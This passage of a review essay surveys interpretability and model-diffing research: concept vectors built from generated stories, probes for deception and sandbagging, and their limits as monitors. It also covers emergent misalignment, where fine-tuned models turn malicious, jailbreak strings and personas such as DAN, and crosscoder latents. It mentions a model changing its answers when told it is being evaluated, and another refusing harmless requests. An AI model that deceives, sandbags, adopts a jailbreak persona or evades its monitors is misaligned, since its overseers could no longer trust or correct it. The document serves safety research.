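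Eight stories per side are enough for a usable detector. The median AUC on held-out stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the subject model. But two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors built from two halves of the full collection were almost identical, with a cosine of at least 0.994.

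Ordinary sampling noise accounts for most of this. If each estimate is the true vector $\mathbf{v}^*$ plus an independent error $\mathbf{e}$ at right angles to it, the expected cosine between two estimates is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}^*\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{v}^*\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert^2}$$

The squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Given values of 0.39 to 0.47 at eight stories, the formula predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at 128, which matches the measurements. It also implies that an eight-story vector is about 50 degrees from the direction that unlimited stories would give. Such a vector can still rank texts fairly well, because much of its error lies in directions largely unrelated to the difference between the two sides. Comparing directions, or adding one to a model's activations, requires more than eight stories.

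The vectors also transfer to kinds of story that the team left out when building them. The median AUC was at least 0.997 for an omitted language, 0.999 for an omitted genre and 0.993 when one model wrote the training stories and the other wrote the test stories. The SAE's living-room latent, by contrast, mostly failed on French. But the direction of a vector depends somewhat on which model wrote the stories. Vectors from the two models' stories had a cosine of about 0.87, compared with 0.994 for vectors from two halves of the same size that each mixed both models' stories.

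These scores are less impressive than they look because the stories are easy to tell apart. A classifier that only counted words and two-word phrases reached a median AUC of 0.986 on the English stories. "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. To test how much the vectors depend on such words, the team replaced the 60 most distinctive words in each of ten pairs with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the vectors. Eight of the ten barely changed, with cosines of 0.94 or higher to the originals, but "utilitarian push" fell to 0.78. A few distinctive words therefore do not explain most of the vectors, though subtler differences in wording might.

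Word counts did worst on contrasts such as egoism versus altruism (0.72) and truthfulness versus lying (0.83). The directions for these pairs were also among the slowest 5 per cent to stabilise, so some of the concepts that matter most for safety need the most stories.

### How the opposite changes the direction

The difference-in-means vector for "calm" depends on what calm is contrasted with. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, with calm at $(1, -1)$, excitement at $(1, 1)$ and sadness at $(-1, -1)$. Calm minus excitement is $(0, -2)$, which measures only low arousal, while calm minus sadness is $(2, 0)$, which measures only pleasantness. Both vectors would carry the label "calm", but they would rank many texts differently.

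Sofroniew and colleagues, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), also built vectors from generated stories, but they compared each emotion with the average of all the others. *From Stories to Features* argues that because most of those other emotions are unpleasant, a vector for calm built this way largely measures whether a text is positive or negative. Adding an emotion to the set would also change the vector.

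Naming an opposite gives the vector a clearer meaning but doesn't remove the positive–negative axis. The largest direction shared by all 1,036 vectors ran from good to bad and accounted for almost a quarter of the total. Just four directions accounted for half, and 46 for 90 per cent. The vector for warmth against coldness had a cosine of 0.94 with the one for empathy against indifference. The team could still distinguish every concept from its nearest neighbour, but the vectors overlap so much that the list of 1,036 concepts is much less varied than its length suggests.

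An antagonist also makes a low score ambiguous. A low score for admitting an error could come from a text about hiding one or from a recipe that mentions no errors. An SAE latent for the same concept has no built-in opposite and is inactive on the recipe.

### Checking the vectors on real text

A probe built from generated stories is useful only if it also works on ordinary text, so the team scored 128,000 conversations between people and chatbots and 128,000 web passages. For each side of each pair, they kept the 128 texts with the strongest scores and marked the tokens responsible. Another language model then judged whether at least one marked passage clearly expressed the concept.

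In every subject model, each of the 1,036 pairs had at least one verified example in at least one of the two collections, and about 90 per cent had 64 or more. Broad contrasts such as formality versus casualness had the most examples, while specialised ones such as safe memory access versus memory errors had the fewest.

This shows that the vectors can find real instances of their concepts, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. The judge accepted only 49 to 54 per cent of the candidates, even though these were the top 0.1 per cent of each ranking. How good that rate is depends on how common the concept is. Half of all randomly chosen texts might pass for formal, so a 50 per cent rate would mean little for formality, but it would be excellent for memory errors, which are much rarer. The judge was also told which concept each passage was supposed to show, which may have led it to accept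 too many.

The check also cannot measure missed cases, because nobody examined the other 127,872 texts. If 1 per cent of all the texts express a concept, 64 genuine examples in the top 128 are only 5 per cent of the 1,280 that exist. The remaining 1,216 could be anywhere below the top 128.

A probe used as a monitor must be judged on both its detection rate and its false-positive rate. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, then among 100,000 replies it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. The vectors can be much less accurate when used for discovery, and Peng and colleagues' defence of mediocre latents applies equally to them.

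The team also tested whether steering with the vectors changes what a model writes. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it generates text. A judge rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it stayed on topic and how fluent it was. The team combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. At the best layer and strength, the combined score averaged 1.24 for Qwen, 1.27 for Llama and 1.18 for Gemma. But at the highest strength, steering Qwen towards the antagonist made 47 per cent of its responses heavily repetitive.

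### Supervised dictionaries with borrowed concepts

Supervised vectors trained on generated data had already outperformed SAEs in early 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary responses without it. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so the training data for a concept cost under a cent. The test set included harder negatives that used a related word in a different sense.

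| Method | Average AUC for detection |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model about each text | 0.929 |
| SAE, with the latent chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| SAE, with the latent that supplied the concept's name | 0.695 |

The supervised methods won, but using labels to pick a latent raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, a much larger difference than the one left between the SAE and the winner. Most of the SAE's deficit therefore came from poorly named latents. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic names, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The data was also easy, since even the word-counting classifier scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini had written all the positive training examples and Gemma all the negative ones, so differences in style could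 have helped every method that learned from them.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the names of latents in Gemma Scope and tested which method could best detect them. They then generated data for all 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope list and trained supervised dictionaries of the same size, but these concepts also came from an SAE, so the supervised methods still depended on unsupervised discovery. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods require knowing the concepts beforehand, and they suggest that supervised and unsupervised methods can complement each other.

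Supervised probes do well on established datasets too. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, built detectors for hallucination, toxicity and other chosen concepts. Some concepts may need several directions in activation space, so instead of a linear probe they fitted a nonlinear classifier $f$ at each layer and computed

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)^{\top}$$

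The gradient $\nabla f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ gives the direction in which a small change to the activation $\mathbf{x}_i$ would most alter the prediction. The leading eigenvectors of $M$ are the directions that most affect predictions across the $n$ training examples. A final classifier combines every layer's activation components along these directions.

The method can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts. On one hallucination benchmark, a detector using Llama-3.1-8B's activations was right 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.2 per cent for GPT-4o as a judge. On another, the two were nearly level, at 68.4 and 66.9 per cent. The detector was trained on examples from each benchmark, which gave it an advantage over GPT-4o, which was only prompted.

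In both studies, a small probe did at least as well as asking a language model about each text. This supports the objector's claim that probes can detect concepts with little compute, but it does not help with finding those concepts. When *Science* published a later version of the hallucination work, co-author Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan told MIT News that language models contain concepts that are "not all actively exposed", but his method can extract such a concept only after a researcher has specified it.

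### A generated dictionary as a discovery tool

Feature Stories used a list of concept pairs drawn up by the team and their language models rather than taken from an SAE. The pairs fell into 148 classes, such as trust and betrayal, jailbreak personas, and AI self-preservation. With a vector for each pair, the team could score a text on every concept after running the subject model once. This keeps compute low enough to generate a long list and select from it statistically, which is the strongest version of the objection.

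They tried something close to it on a type of jailbreak that adds a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. An optimisation algorithm chooses the string to make the model comply, and nobody can tell from reading it why it works. The team recorded the activation just before the model's reply, with and without the string, and ranked all 1,036 pairs by how much the cosine changed.

In Qwen, one of the largest movements was towards fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher. This is an interesting lead because the gibberish looks like a cipher. Most of Qwen's other top results, such as compliance with hypothetical framings, only indicate that the model was about to comply. Like explaining a bad restaurant review by the diner's disappointment, this mostly restates what needs explaining.

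Llama's top ten on one dataset included movements from inclusive to exclusive design and from guilt to innocence, which are hard to connect with the attack. When a list lacks the right concept, another concept still ranks first, possibly because its vector points in a similar direction. The researchers warn that a high score can come from a nearby concept. An SAE's dictionary can have gaps too, but its reconstruction error at least shows how much of an activation it fails to capture, while the ranking of generated concepts had no such check.

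### The hindsight problem

Once an SAE has found a concept and a researcher has its name, the concept is easy to reproduce with generated data. She can describe it in one sentence, generate the stories and build a vector that may well detect it better than the original latent. This would not show that she could have found the concept without the SAE. Any comparison that starts with concept names has the same limitation, including AxBench, which started with thousands of them.

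OpenAI's work on *emergent misalignment* illustrates the difficulty. Betley and others had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked one model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. It was unclear why such narrow training affected behaviour so broadly.

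They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text. Then they ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and narrowed down the latents:

1. For each latent, they subtracted its average activation in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned model, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving the text coherent.
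3. They named the ten from the texts on which they were most active.

The most influential latent represents what the team calls a "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Training on bad advice may therefore strengthen a malicious character that the model had already learned to represent.

Chen and colleagues published *Persona vectors* (2025) a month later. According to *From Stories to Features*, they automatically generated prompts that bring out opposing character traits and built vectors from the contrast. Their method starts with the name of the trait, so it could produce a good vector for a toxic persona, but only if somebody already suspected that the answer was a persona.

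There are good reasons to think someone would have suspected it. Users had long jailbroken chatbots by asking them to play characters such as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now". When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad advice, its written reasoning also sometimes mentioned DAN, "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy" persona. A language model reading those transcripts could have proposed the concept without access to any activations.

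However, Wang and colleagues point out that the natural description of the training task, producing insecure code, is very different from the natural description of the result, being generally evil. A list of concepts drawn from either description might have missed a character that links them. Even with "persona" on the list, a researcher would have needed a way to pick it out from the other candidates.

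OpenAI's procedure starts by computing a difference in means for each SAE latent. A researcher could compute the same before-and-after difference along each of the 1,036 vectors in the generated dictionary from Feature Stories, then steer with the ones that changed most. If a persona vector ranked first, the SAE would have been unnecessary in this case. Wang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

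Running the test now would not settle the matter. Feature Stories has a class for jailbreak personas, but the team compiled its list of concepts more than a year after OpenAI's result. A current language model that suggests personas as the cause of emergent misalignment may have learned this from the paper. A fair test would use a list of concepts fixed before the result was known, or a language model whose training data predates it.

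The follow-up work gives some idea of what a list would need to contain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to compare four open models before and after misalignment training. The latents that grew stronger related to jailbreak personas, deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Any sensible list would include deception and manipulation, and the classes in Feature Stories cover both. Sarcasm is less obvious, so it is a better example of a familiar concept whose relevance might not occur to anyone.

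### From stories about a behaviour to the behaviour itself

A probe for deception is most useful if it detects deception by the subject model. In the generated stories, the deceiver is a character, and the subject model only reads about it. The activations might represent "this text describes a lie" in one way and "what I am writing is false" in another. Testing the probe on held-out stories or examples from the web would not show which of these it detects.

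Some experiments with Feature Stories test the model's own behaviour more directly, and the clearest used the jailbreak strings. For each model and dataset, the researchers took the five vectors that had moved most and steered against the movement, changing only the activation on the last token before the reply. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen's average harmfulness score fell from 0.53 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random vectors of the same size lowered it only to 0.38. Llama's score fell from 0.34 to 0.20, compared with 0.33 for random vectors. Gemma's score was already low and hardly changed. The steering caused almost no refusals of harmless requests. Vectors built from fiction can therefore affect whether some models comply with real harmful requests.

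Their evidence from the models' reasoning is weaker. The team tracked vectors for uncertainty while Qwen worked through 698 science and mathematics questions. The activations moved sharply towards confidence near the end of problems it got right, but not on problems it got wrong. However, 63 of the 127 wrong attempts never finished or gave an answer, so they had no conclusion in which confidence could have risen. The difference may partly reflect whether the model finished reasoning, rather than whether it was correct.

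They also gave models coding tasks that could not be solved honestly. As failures accumulated, activations moved towards fear in all three subject models. No independent measure of fear exists to check this against, and the researchers had chosen the layer and token position that showed the clearest pattern for each model.

A direct test needs cases where the model actually misbehaves. PaperNotes' *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* summarises a 2026 conference paper that compared four sources of training data for probes. The first was *off-policy* data, text that the subject model did not write. In the other three, the model produced the behaviour itself, either when a prompt told it to, when the situation gave it an incentive, or naturally. Probes generalised well for behaviours that are evident in the text. For deception, sycophancy (telling users what they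 want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), accuracy tended to drop when the subject matter changed.

Generated stories are off-policy data for any model that did not write them, so the result bears directly on Feature Stories. It suggests that the vectors for formality or hostility will transfer better than those for lying. The same false statement can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on whether the model has the correct answer. A story can state which it is, but a real transcript may contain no clue.

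According to PaperNotes, the paper recommends testing probes on cases where the model had an incentive to misbehave before relying on them as monitors. Such cases are harder to produce than stories, because someone has to build a situation that creates that incentive and then show that the model deceived the user rather than making a mistake.

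## Summarising a model's outputs without looking inside

The objection's last premise is that a language model can catch whatever the list of proposed concepts leaves out by reading and summarising the subject model's outputs. Most tests of this premise involve *model diffing*, which means finding systematic differences between two models without specifying them beforehand. The two might be successive releases, or one model before and after further training. Benchmarks miss some changes because they measure only what their designers thought to test. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest that comparing it with the previous version might have flagged the change before the public saw it.

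In a black-box comparison, two models answer the same prompts. Researchers have two main ways to summarise the thousands of responses as a short list of statements of the form "model A does X more than model B".

### From responses to a list of differences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models both to propose and to score differences between two models' outputs. GPT-4o compares pairs of responses in batches of five and proposes axes on which the models differ, such as tone, from formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge each pair on each axis, scoring it 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if model B's is higher and 0 if they are equal. The average score over all pairs measures how consistently the axis separates the models, and VibeCheck drops axes with an average near zero or too little agreement between the judges. A simple classifier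 then uses the remaining axes to predict which model wrote which response, and GPT-4o proposes new axes based on the pairs the classifier got wrong.

On real conversations with Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, VibeCheck's axes identified the right model 80 per cent of the time and predicted which response the user preferred 61 per cent of the time. Llama was friendlier, funnier and more willing to be controversial than GPT-4. Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck with an earlier study in which 200 people looked for differences between GPT-3.5's answers and human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that GPT-3.5 makes up facts and takes questions literally where people pick up a hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to GPT-4o, since both are weaknesses of GPT models, so a summariser may overlook faults it shares with the subject model.

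Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built an improved version with four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads every pair of responses and lists the differences it notices.
2. A program replaces the models' names with a neutral placeholder, turns each description into an embedding and clusters the embeddings. Without the names, "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster.
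3. Gemini summarises each cluster as a single hypothesis.
4. The program restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the descriptions pointed to. It discards clusters in which that majority is below 65 per cent.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) present the SAE version in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They feed each response to a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of about 61,500 named latents are active on at least one token. For each latent, they calculate the share of model A's responses that activate it and subtract the share of model B's. They keep the 200 latents with the largest differences. A language model then renames each latent and merges the names into at most ten hypotheses.

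In both approaches, a language model therefore writes the final list. In the first, it also decides what counts as a difference in each pair, and a pattern emerges only if the language model describes the same thing in similar words many times. In the second, the language model explains differences found by counting.

### Larger differences or better ones?

Jiang and colleagues first tested their method on texts with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. A language model compared the top five latents with the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for changes of tone.

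The next tests used real models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than the closest of nine other models. LLaVA-Next, a chatbot that also handles images, sometimes inserted a stray "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers. This kind of nonsense was 8.6 percentage points more common than in Vicuna, the model LLaVA-Next was built on. With a system prompt stating that it was being evaluated, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more structured and academic answers to coding problems.

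Jiang and colleagues had a language model check every response for every hypothesis and measured how much more often one model showed the behaviour. On average, the SAE's hypotheses described larger differences than those from two language-model baselines, one that summarised the differences and one that clustered them. The baselines also used two to eight times as many tokens. The difference in token use is greatest when there are many models to compare, because the reader model processes each response only once, whereas the baselines reread the responses for every comparison.

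Kempf and colleagues reached a different verdict, though not because they belong to a rival camp: Neel Nanda is an author of both papers, and Lisa Dunlap, who led VibeCheck, is an author of the SAE one. Part of their disagreement is about the measure. They separate how often a hypothesis applies from how often it points to the right model. For each of $n$ prompts, a judge reads both responses without knowing which model the hypothesis favours. The verdict $J(h, t_i)$ is 1 if hypothesis $h$ applies and points to the right model, −1 if it applies but points to the wrong one, and 0 if it does not apply. Then

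$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

The first quantity is the hypothesis's *frequency* and the second its *accuracy*. The earlier measure, in these terms, is the share of prompts with a verdict of 1 minus the share with a verdict of −1. The first share is $f \cdot \text{acc}$ and the second is $f \cdot (1 - \text{acc})$, so the difference is

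$$f(h)\,\bigl(2\,\text{acc}(h) - 1\bigr)$$

A hypothesis that is always right but applies to only 10 per cent of prompts scores 0.1, the same as one that is right 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance, and applies to every prompt.

The combined score also favours common behaviours over serious ones. In one of Kempf and colleagues' experiments, the hypothesis that a model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had an accuracy of 100 per cent and a frequency of 3.4 per cent, for a score of 0.034. The hypothesis that the same model writes shorter answers had an accuracy of 94.2 per cent and a frequency of 82.6 per cent, for a score of 0.73, more than twenty times as high.

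They added two ratings from 1 to 5, each averaged over three language models. *Interestingness* is how much a practitioner would care about the difference if it were real. *Abstraction* runs from single tokens and punctuation at 1 to broad patterns of behaviour at 5.

Kempf and colleagues also improved the SAE method by giving the reader model the prompts as well as the responses. Jiang and colleagues had given it only the responses, but "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" Kempf and colleagues then applied both methods to the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on 500 others.

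| Models compared | Found by both | Language model only | SAE only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers; invented facts | Promotion of aggressive, rapid-growth strategies |
| Gemma-2-9B before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter answers; repetitive text | Invented facts | Patterns in how answers end |
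| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer version | – | More mathematical notation, stated outright |

The financial-advice model is a case of emergent misalignment, and both methods detected the harm. The language model described it plainly, while the SAE's closest hypothesis was that the model gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often "presented as a simplified or overly confident solution". This looser wording applied to 17.2 per cent of prompts instead of 3.4, with an accuracy of 96.5 per cent. Only the language model reported that answers had become shorter, falling from an average of 496 tokens to 68. A latent is active or inactive on particular tokens, so a method that counts latents could miss a property of the whole answer, such as its length.

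Kempf and colleagues checked some of the Gemini findings by searching the text for the relevant symbols. Tables appeared in 13.9 per cent of the newer version's responses, up from 0.7 per cent, and equations in 11.1 per cent, up from 5.2 per cent. The language model wrote that the newer version uses tables to organise information, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables.

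That contrast held throughout, with average abstraction between 3.8 and 4.3 for the language model and between 2.4 and 3.5 for the SAE. The two were close on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, although the SAE was more accurate on the Gemini pair, at 72.3 per cent against 63.4. Interestingness was low for both, with averages between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5.

The two papers conflict less than their headlines suggest. Jiang and colleagues had also observed that SAE hypotheses are more granular, but used a measure that rewards large differences. Kempf and colleagues compared the methods on quality, so their results don't contradict the earlier claim about cost. On quality, the later comparison is the better guide because it improved both methods and separately measured what the earlier score combined. However, it covers only three pairs of models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the descriptions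 of differences and judged the hypotheses, which may have helped the language-model method. The scores apply only to hypotheses that a method produced, so neither paper measures how many real differences were missed.

The SAE has a clearer advantage in a related task, finding unexpected links between two concepts in the same collection of texts. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each pair of latents appeared together and looked for pairs that were strongly linked but unrelated in meaning. To test this, they hid ten texts with artificial links, such as Croatian writing full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the links, while a language model that read the same texts and listed correlations found them in only some shuffles of the texts.

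Jiang and colleagues used the same method on the training data for Tulu-3, an open chatbot. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses, because many of the answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The language-model baseline did not find this. They then wrote new prompts and confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase. Even a coding problem could trigger it if the problem had several parts and a named character, a pattern few people would have put on a list of concepts to test.

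### Why both methods missed the assumed user

The Gemma model in the table was trained to have one behaviour, assuming that the user is a woman. Neither method found it, and both reported side effects of the training instead. Kempf and colleagues wanted to know whether the methods had failed to detect the behaviour or it was missing from the responses.

The training had worked. When asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", the trained model assumed the user was female, as intended. But few people ask chatbots questions like that. A language model rated the 1,000 WildChat prompts for how likely they were to bring out an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Kempf and colleagues generated 200 responses to each of the 57 from both the original and the trained model. Each model assumed a female user in fewer than 7 per cent of its responses. The original model did so slightly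 more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger set of 513 prompts, picked from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

The judge was unreliable on this question too. Two responses about packing for Morocco advised modest dress, "especially for women", but the judge labelled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral.

The methods missed the assumption because the sample contained almost no evidence of it, so a better summariser would have missed it too. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, and later tests of hidden behaviours bear on that. They also think that a set of prompts aimed at gender might have been enough. But someone who writes such prompts already suspects that gender matters, and so supplies the concept that the method was meant to discover.

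Output-based methods work very well when a behaviour shows up in the text. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticise VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical tests and add them. To compare two models, they group prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes one hypothesis about how the models differ. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each response, uses the hypothesis to score new responses. The researchers keep the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

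Pope and colleagues tested the system by comparing a Gemini model with a copy instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran the comparison four times for each persona, and every run produced at least one matching hypothesis. On average, 65 per cent of the prompt groups revealed the persona, even though none had been written for it. However, they had chosen the 36 from a set of 135 because the others might not show reliably in open-ended text, and the assumed user would probably have been excluded for the same reason. The result therefore measures how well the system identifies behaviour that is visible in the model's outputs.

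### How rare a behaviour can be

Even when a behaviour does show in the text, a sample may not contain it. If a model shows the behaviour in a proportion $p$ of its responses, the chance of at least one example among $n$ independent responses is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The harmful advice appeared in response to 3.4 per cent of prompts, so a sample of 100 responses has about a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one example ($1 - 0.966^{100}$). VibeCheck reads only 20 pairs in its first round, which gives it about a 50 per cent chance. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 responses, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing an example ($1 - 0.9999^{1000}$), and an investigator would need about 30,000 responses to be 95 per cent sure of seeing one. A behaviour this rare can still matter, since a chatbot with a million conversations a day would show it about a hundred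 times daily.

A behaviour must also appear more than once in a sample to be included in a summary. Suppose the language-model method needs five similar descriptions to form a cluster. In a sample of 1,000 responses, a behaviour that occurs once per 1,000 responses on average has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once, but only about a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing at least five times. Summaries are therefore good for describing a model's common behaviours but bad for finding rare ones.

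An SAE applied to the same sample has the same limit, because no latent can be active on a response that the model never gave. Ranking latents by frequency also discards rare behaviours, just as clustering does. Jiang and colleagues ignored any latent with a frequency difference below 3 percentage points, so they would have missed a behaviour that appeared in 2 per cent of one model's responses and none of the other's. With 61,500 latents, a lower threshold would produce many false alarms.

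The SAE's lower cost helps a little. If reading with an SAE costs an eighth as much, a budget for 1,000 responses covers 8,000, leaving aside the cost of generating them. The chance that the sample includes the one-in-10,000 behaviour then rises from about 10 to 55 per cent.

Another option is automated screening, in which a language model reads each response separately instead of summarising many. It can flag a single response, such as a suggestion to rob a bank, even if there is no wider pattern. Screening also has a part in the search for what transcripts leave out. It works for behaviour that is obviously alarming, but it would miss an answer that happens to assume the user is a woman, because that answer would not seem unusual on its own.

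### Reading the compared models' own activations

Every method compared so far is black-box, including the SAE method, because its SAE reads a reader model's activations, not the subject model's. Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE method did better, and Kempf and colleagues found a tie, but neither result is evidence for or against looking inside the subject model.

Kempf and colleagues tried one method that uses slightly more than text. Many models can output the probability of each possible next token, so the researchers looked for points in a response where two models' probabilities differed most, and had each model continue from there. The continuations differed mainly in formatting, such as whether a heading used bold type or hash signs.

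A *crosscoder* does read the models being compared. It resembles an SAE, but learns one dictionary for two models at once. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder has to rebuild both sets of activations from the same few latents. Each latent $i$ therefore has two decoder vectors, $\mathbf{d}_i^A$ for model A and $\mathbf{d}_i^B$ for model B, and their relative lengths show which model it belongs to:

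$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_i^B\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that the two models share the latent, and a value near 1 means that only model A uses it.

A shared latent reduces the error for both models, so training favours shared latents over exclusive ones. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of only 0.89. They addressed this by dividing the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Latents assigned to A cannot help reconstruct B, so training does not push them to become shared. In a simulation with known answers, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but also produced more false positives.

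They trained it on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chat logs. Language models named the latents, and the researchers picked out names that sounded potentially concerning and tested those by steering. The two comparisons turned up several latents that control behaviour:

- In Qwen, one latent governs agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses a question about Tiananmen Square. With the latent suppressed it gives a more truthful answer, and with the latent amplified it produces propaganda. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen has a similar latent.
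- In Llama, amplifying another latent turns balanced answers into claims of American superiority.
- In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a latent controls refusals on copyright grounds. Suppressing it makes the model attempt song lyrics, mostly invented ones. Amplifying it makes the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

The political latents are weaker evidence for discovery than they seem, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect them. The copyright latent, which they had not expected, is the best example here of an unknown concept, but finding it may not have required looking inside the models. GPT-OSS-20B often refuses requests for copyrighted text and the DeepSeek model readily attempts them, so a summary of responses to such requests would probably have revealed the difference. The crosscoder's advantage was that nobody had to think of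 making those requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared their design with other crosscoders, not with a summariser, so it is unclear how large that advantage is.

Results also vary from run to run. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the same work, the Communist Party latent appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Hong Kong's political status, appeared in only two or three. Most latents that looked exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the post describes the method as a screening tool whose findings need checking. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that if, for example, a latent for confessing past faults appears only in a fine-tuned model, this does not establish that the model uses it, or that the original model could not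 be steered towards confessing.

Crosscoders have particular difficulty with narrow fine-tuning, the kind that produced the assumed-user model. The changes are small and rare, so leaving them out hardly increases the reconstruction error, and the few latents allowed on each token go to what the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the training objective for the difference between the two models' activations. If $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the activations before and after fine-tuning, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{b}}$ are the crosscoder's versions of them, the new term is

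$$\lVert(\mathbf{b} - \mathbf{a}) - (\hat{\mathbf{b}} - \hat{\mathbf{a}})\rVert_2^2$$

Only latents outside the shared part of the dictionary can contribute to the predicted difference. The crosscoder now incurs a separate penalty if it fails to capture a small change.

The method was tested on ten fine-tuned models. Some had learned false facts, some were misaligned, and one hinted at a secret word without saying it. In each case, the method found latents that changed the trained behaviour when used for steering. It outperformed earlier SAE-based methods but only matched simpler white-box methods that examine the difference in activations without learning a dictionary. For narrow fine-tuning, there is decent evidence that reading activations is useful, but much less that it requires a dictionary.

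A crosscoder also produces thousands of latents that the user has to name, and the names can be misleading. In GPT-OSS-20B, automatic interpretation labelled one latent as about OpenAI in general. When Jiralerspong and Bricken amplified the latent, the model's outputs identified it as ChatGPT.

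## Naming what an unsupervised method finds

An SAE's latents have no names until a language model supplies them, so unsupervised discovery also depends on generated labels, but at a later step. To generate stories, a language model starts from a name and writes text to fit it. An SAE reverses this order, since training first produces the texts that activate a latent and a language model then writes a name to fit them. One can fairly argue that both methods lose any concept the language model cannot put into words.

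### How a latent gets its name

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the usual procedure:

1. They run the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active.
2. They give a naming model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages that activate the latent. Each passage is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed. The model writes a short description of what the passages share.
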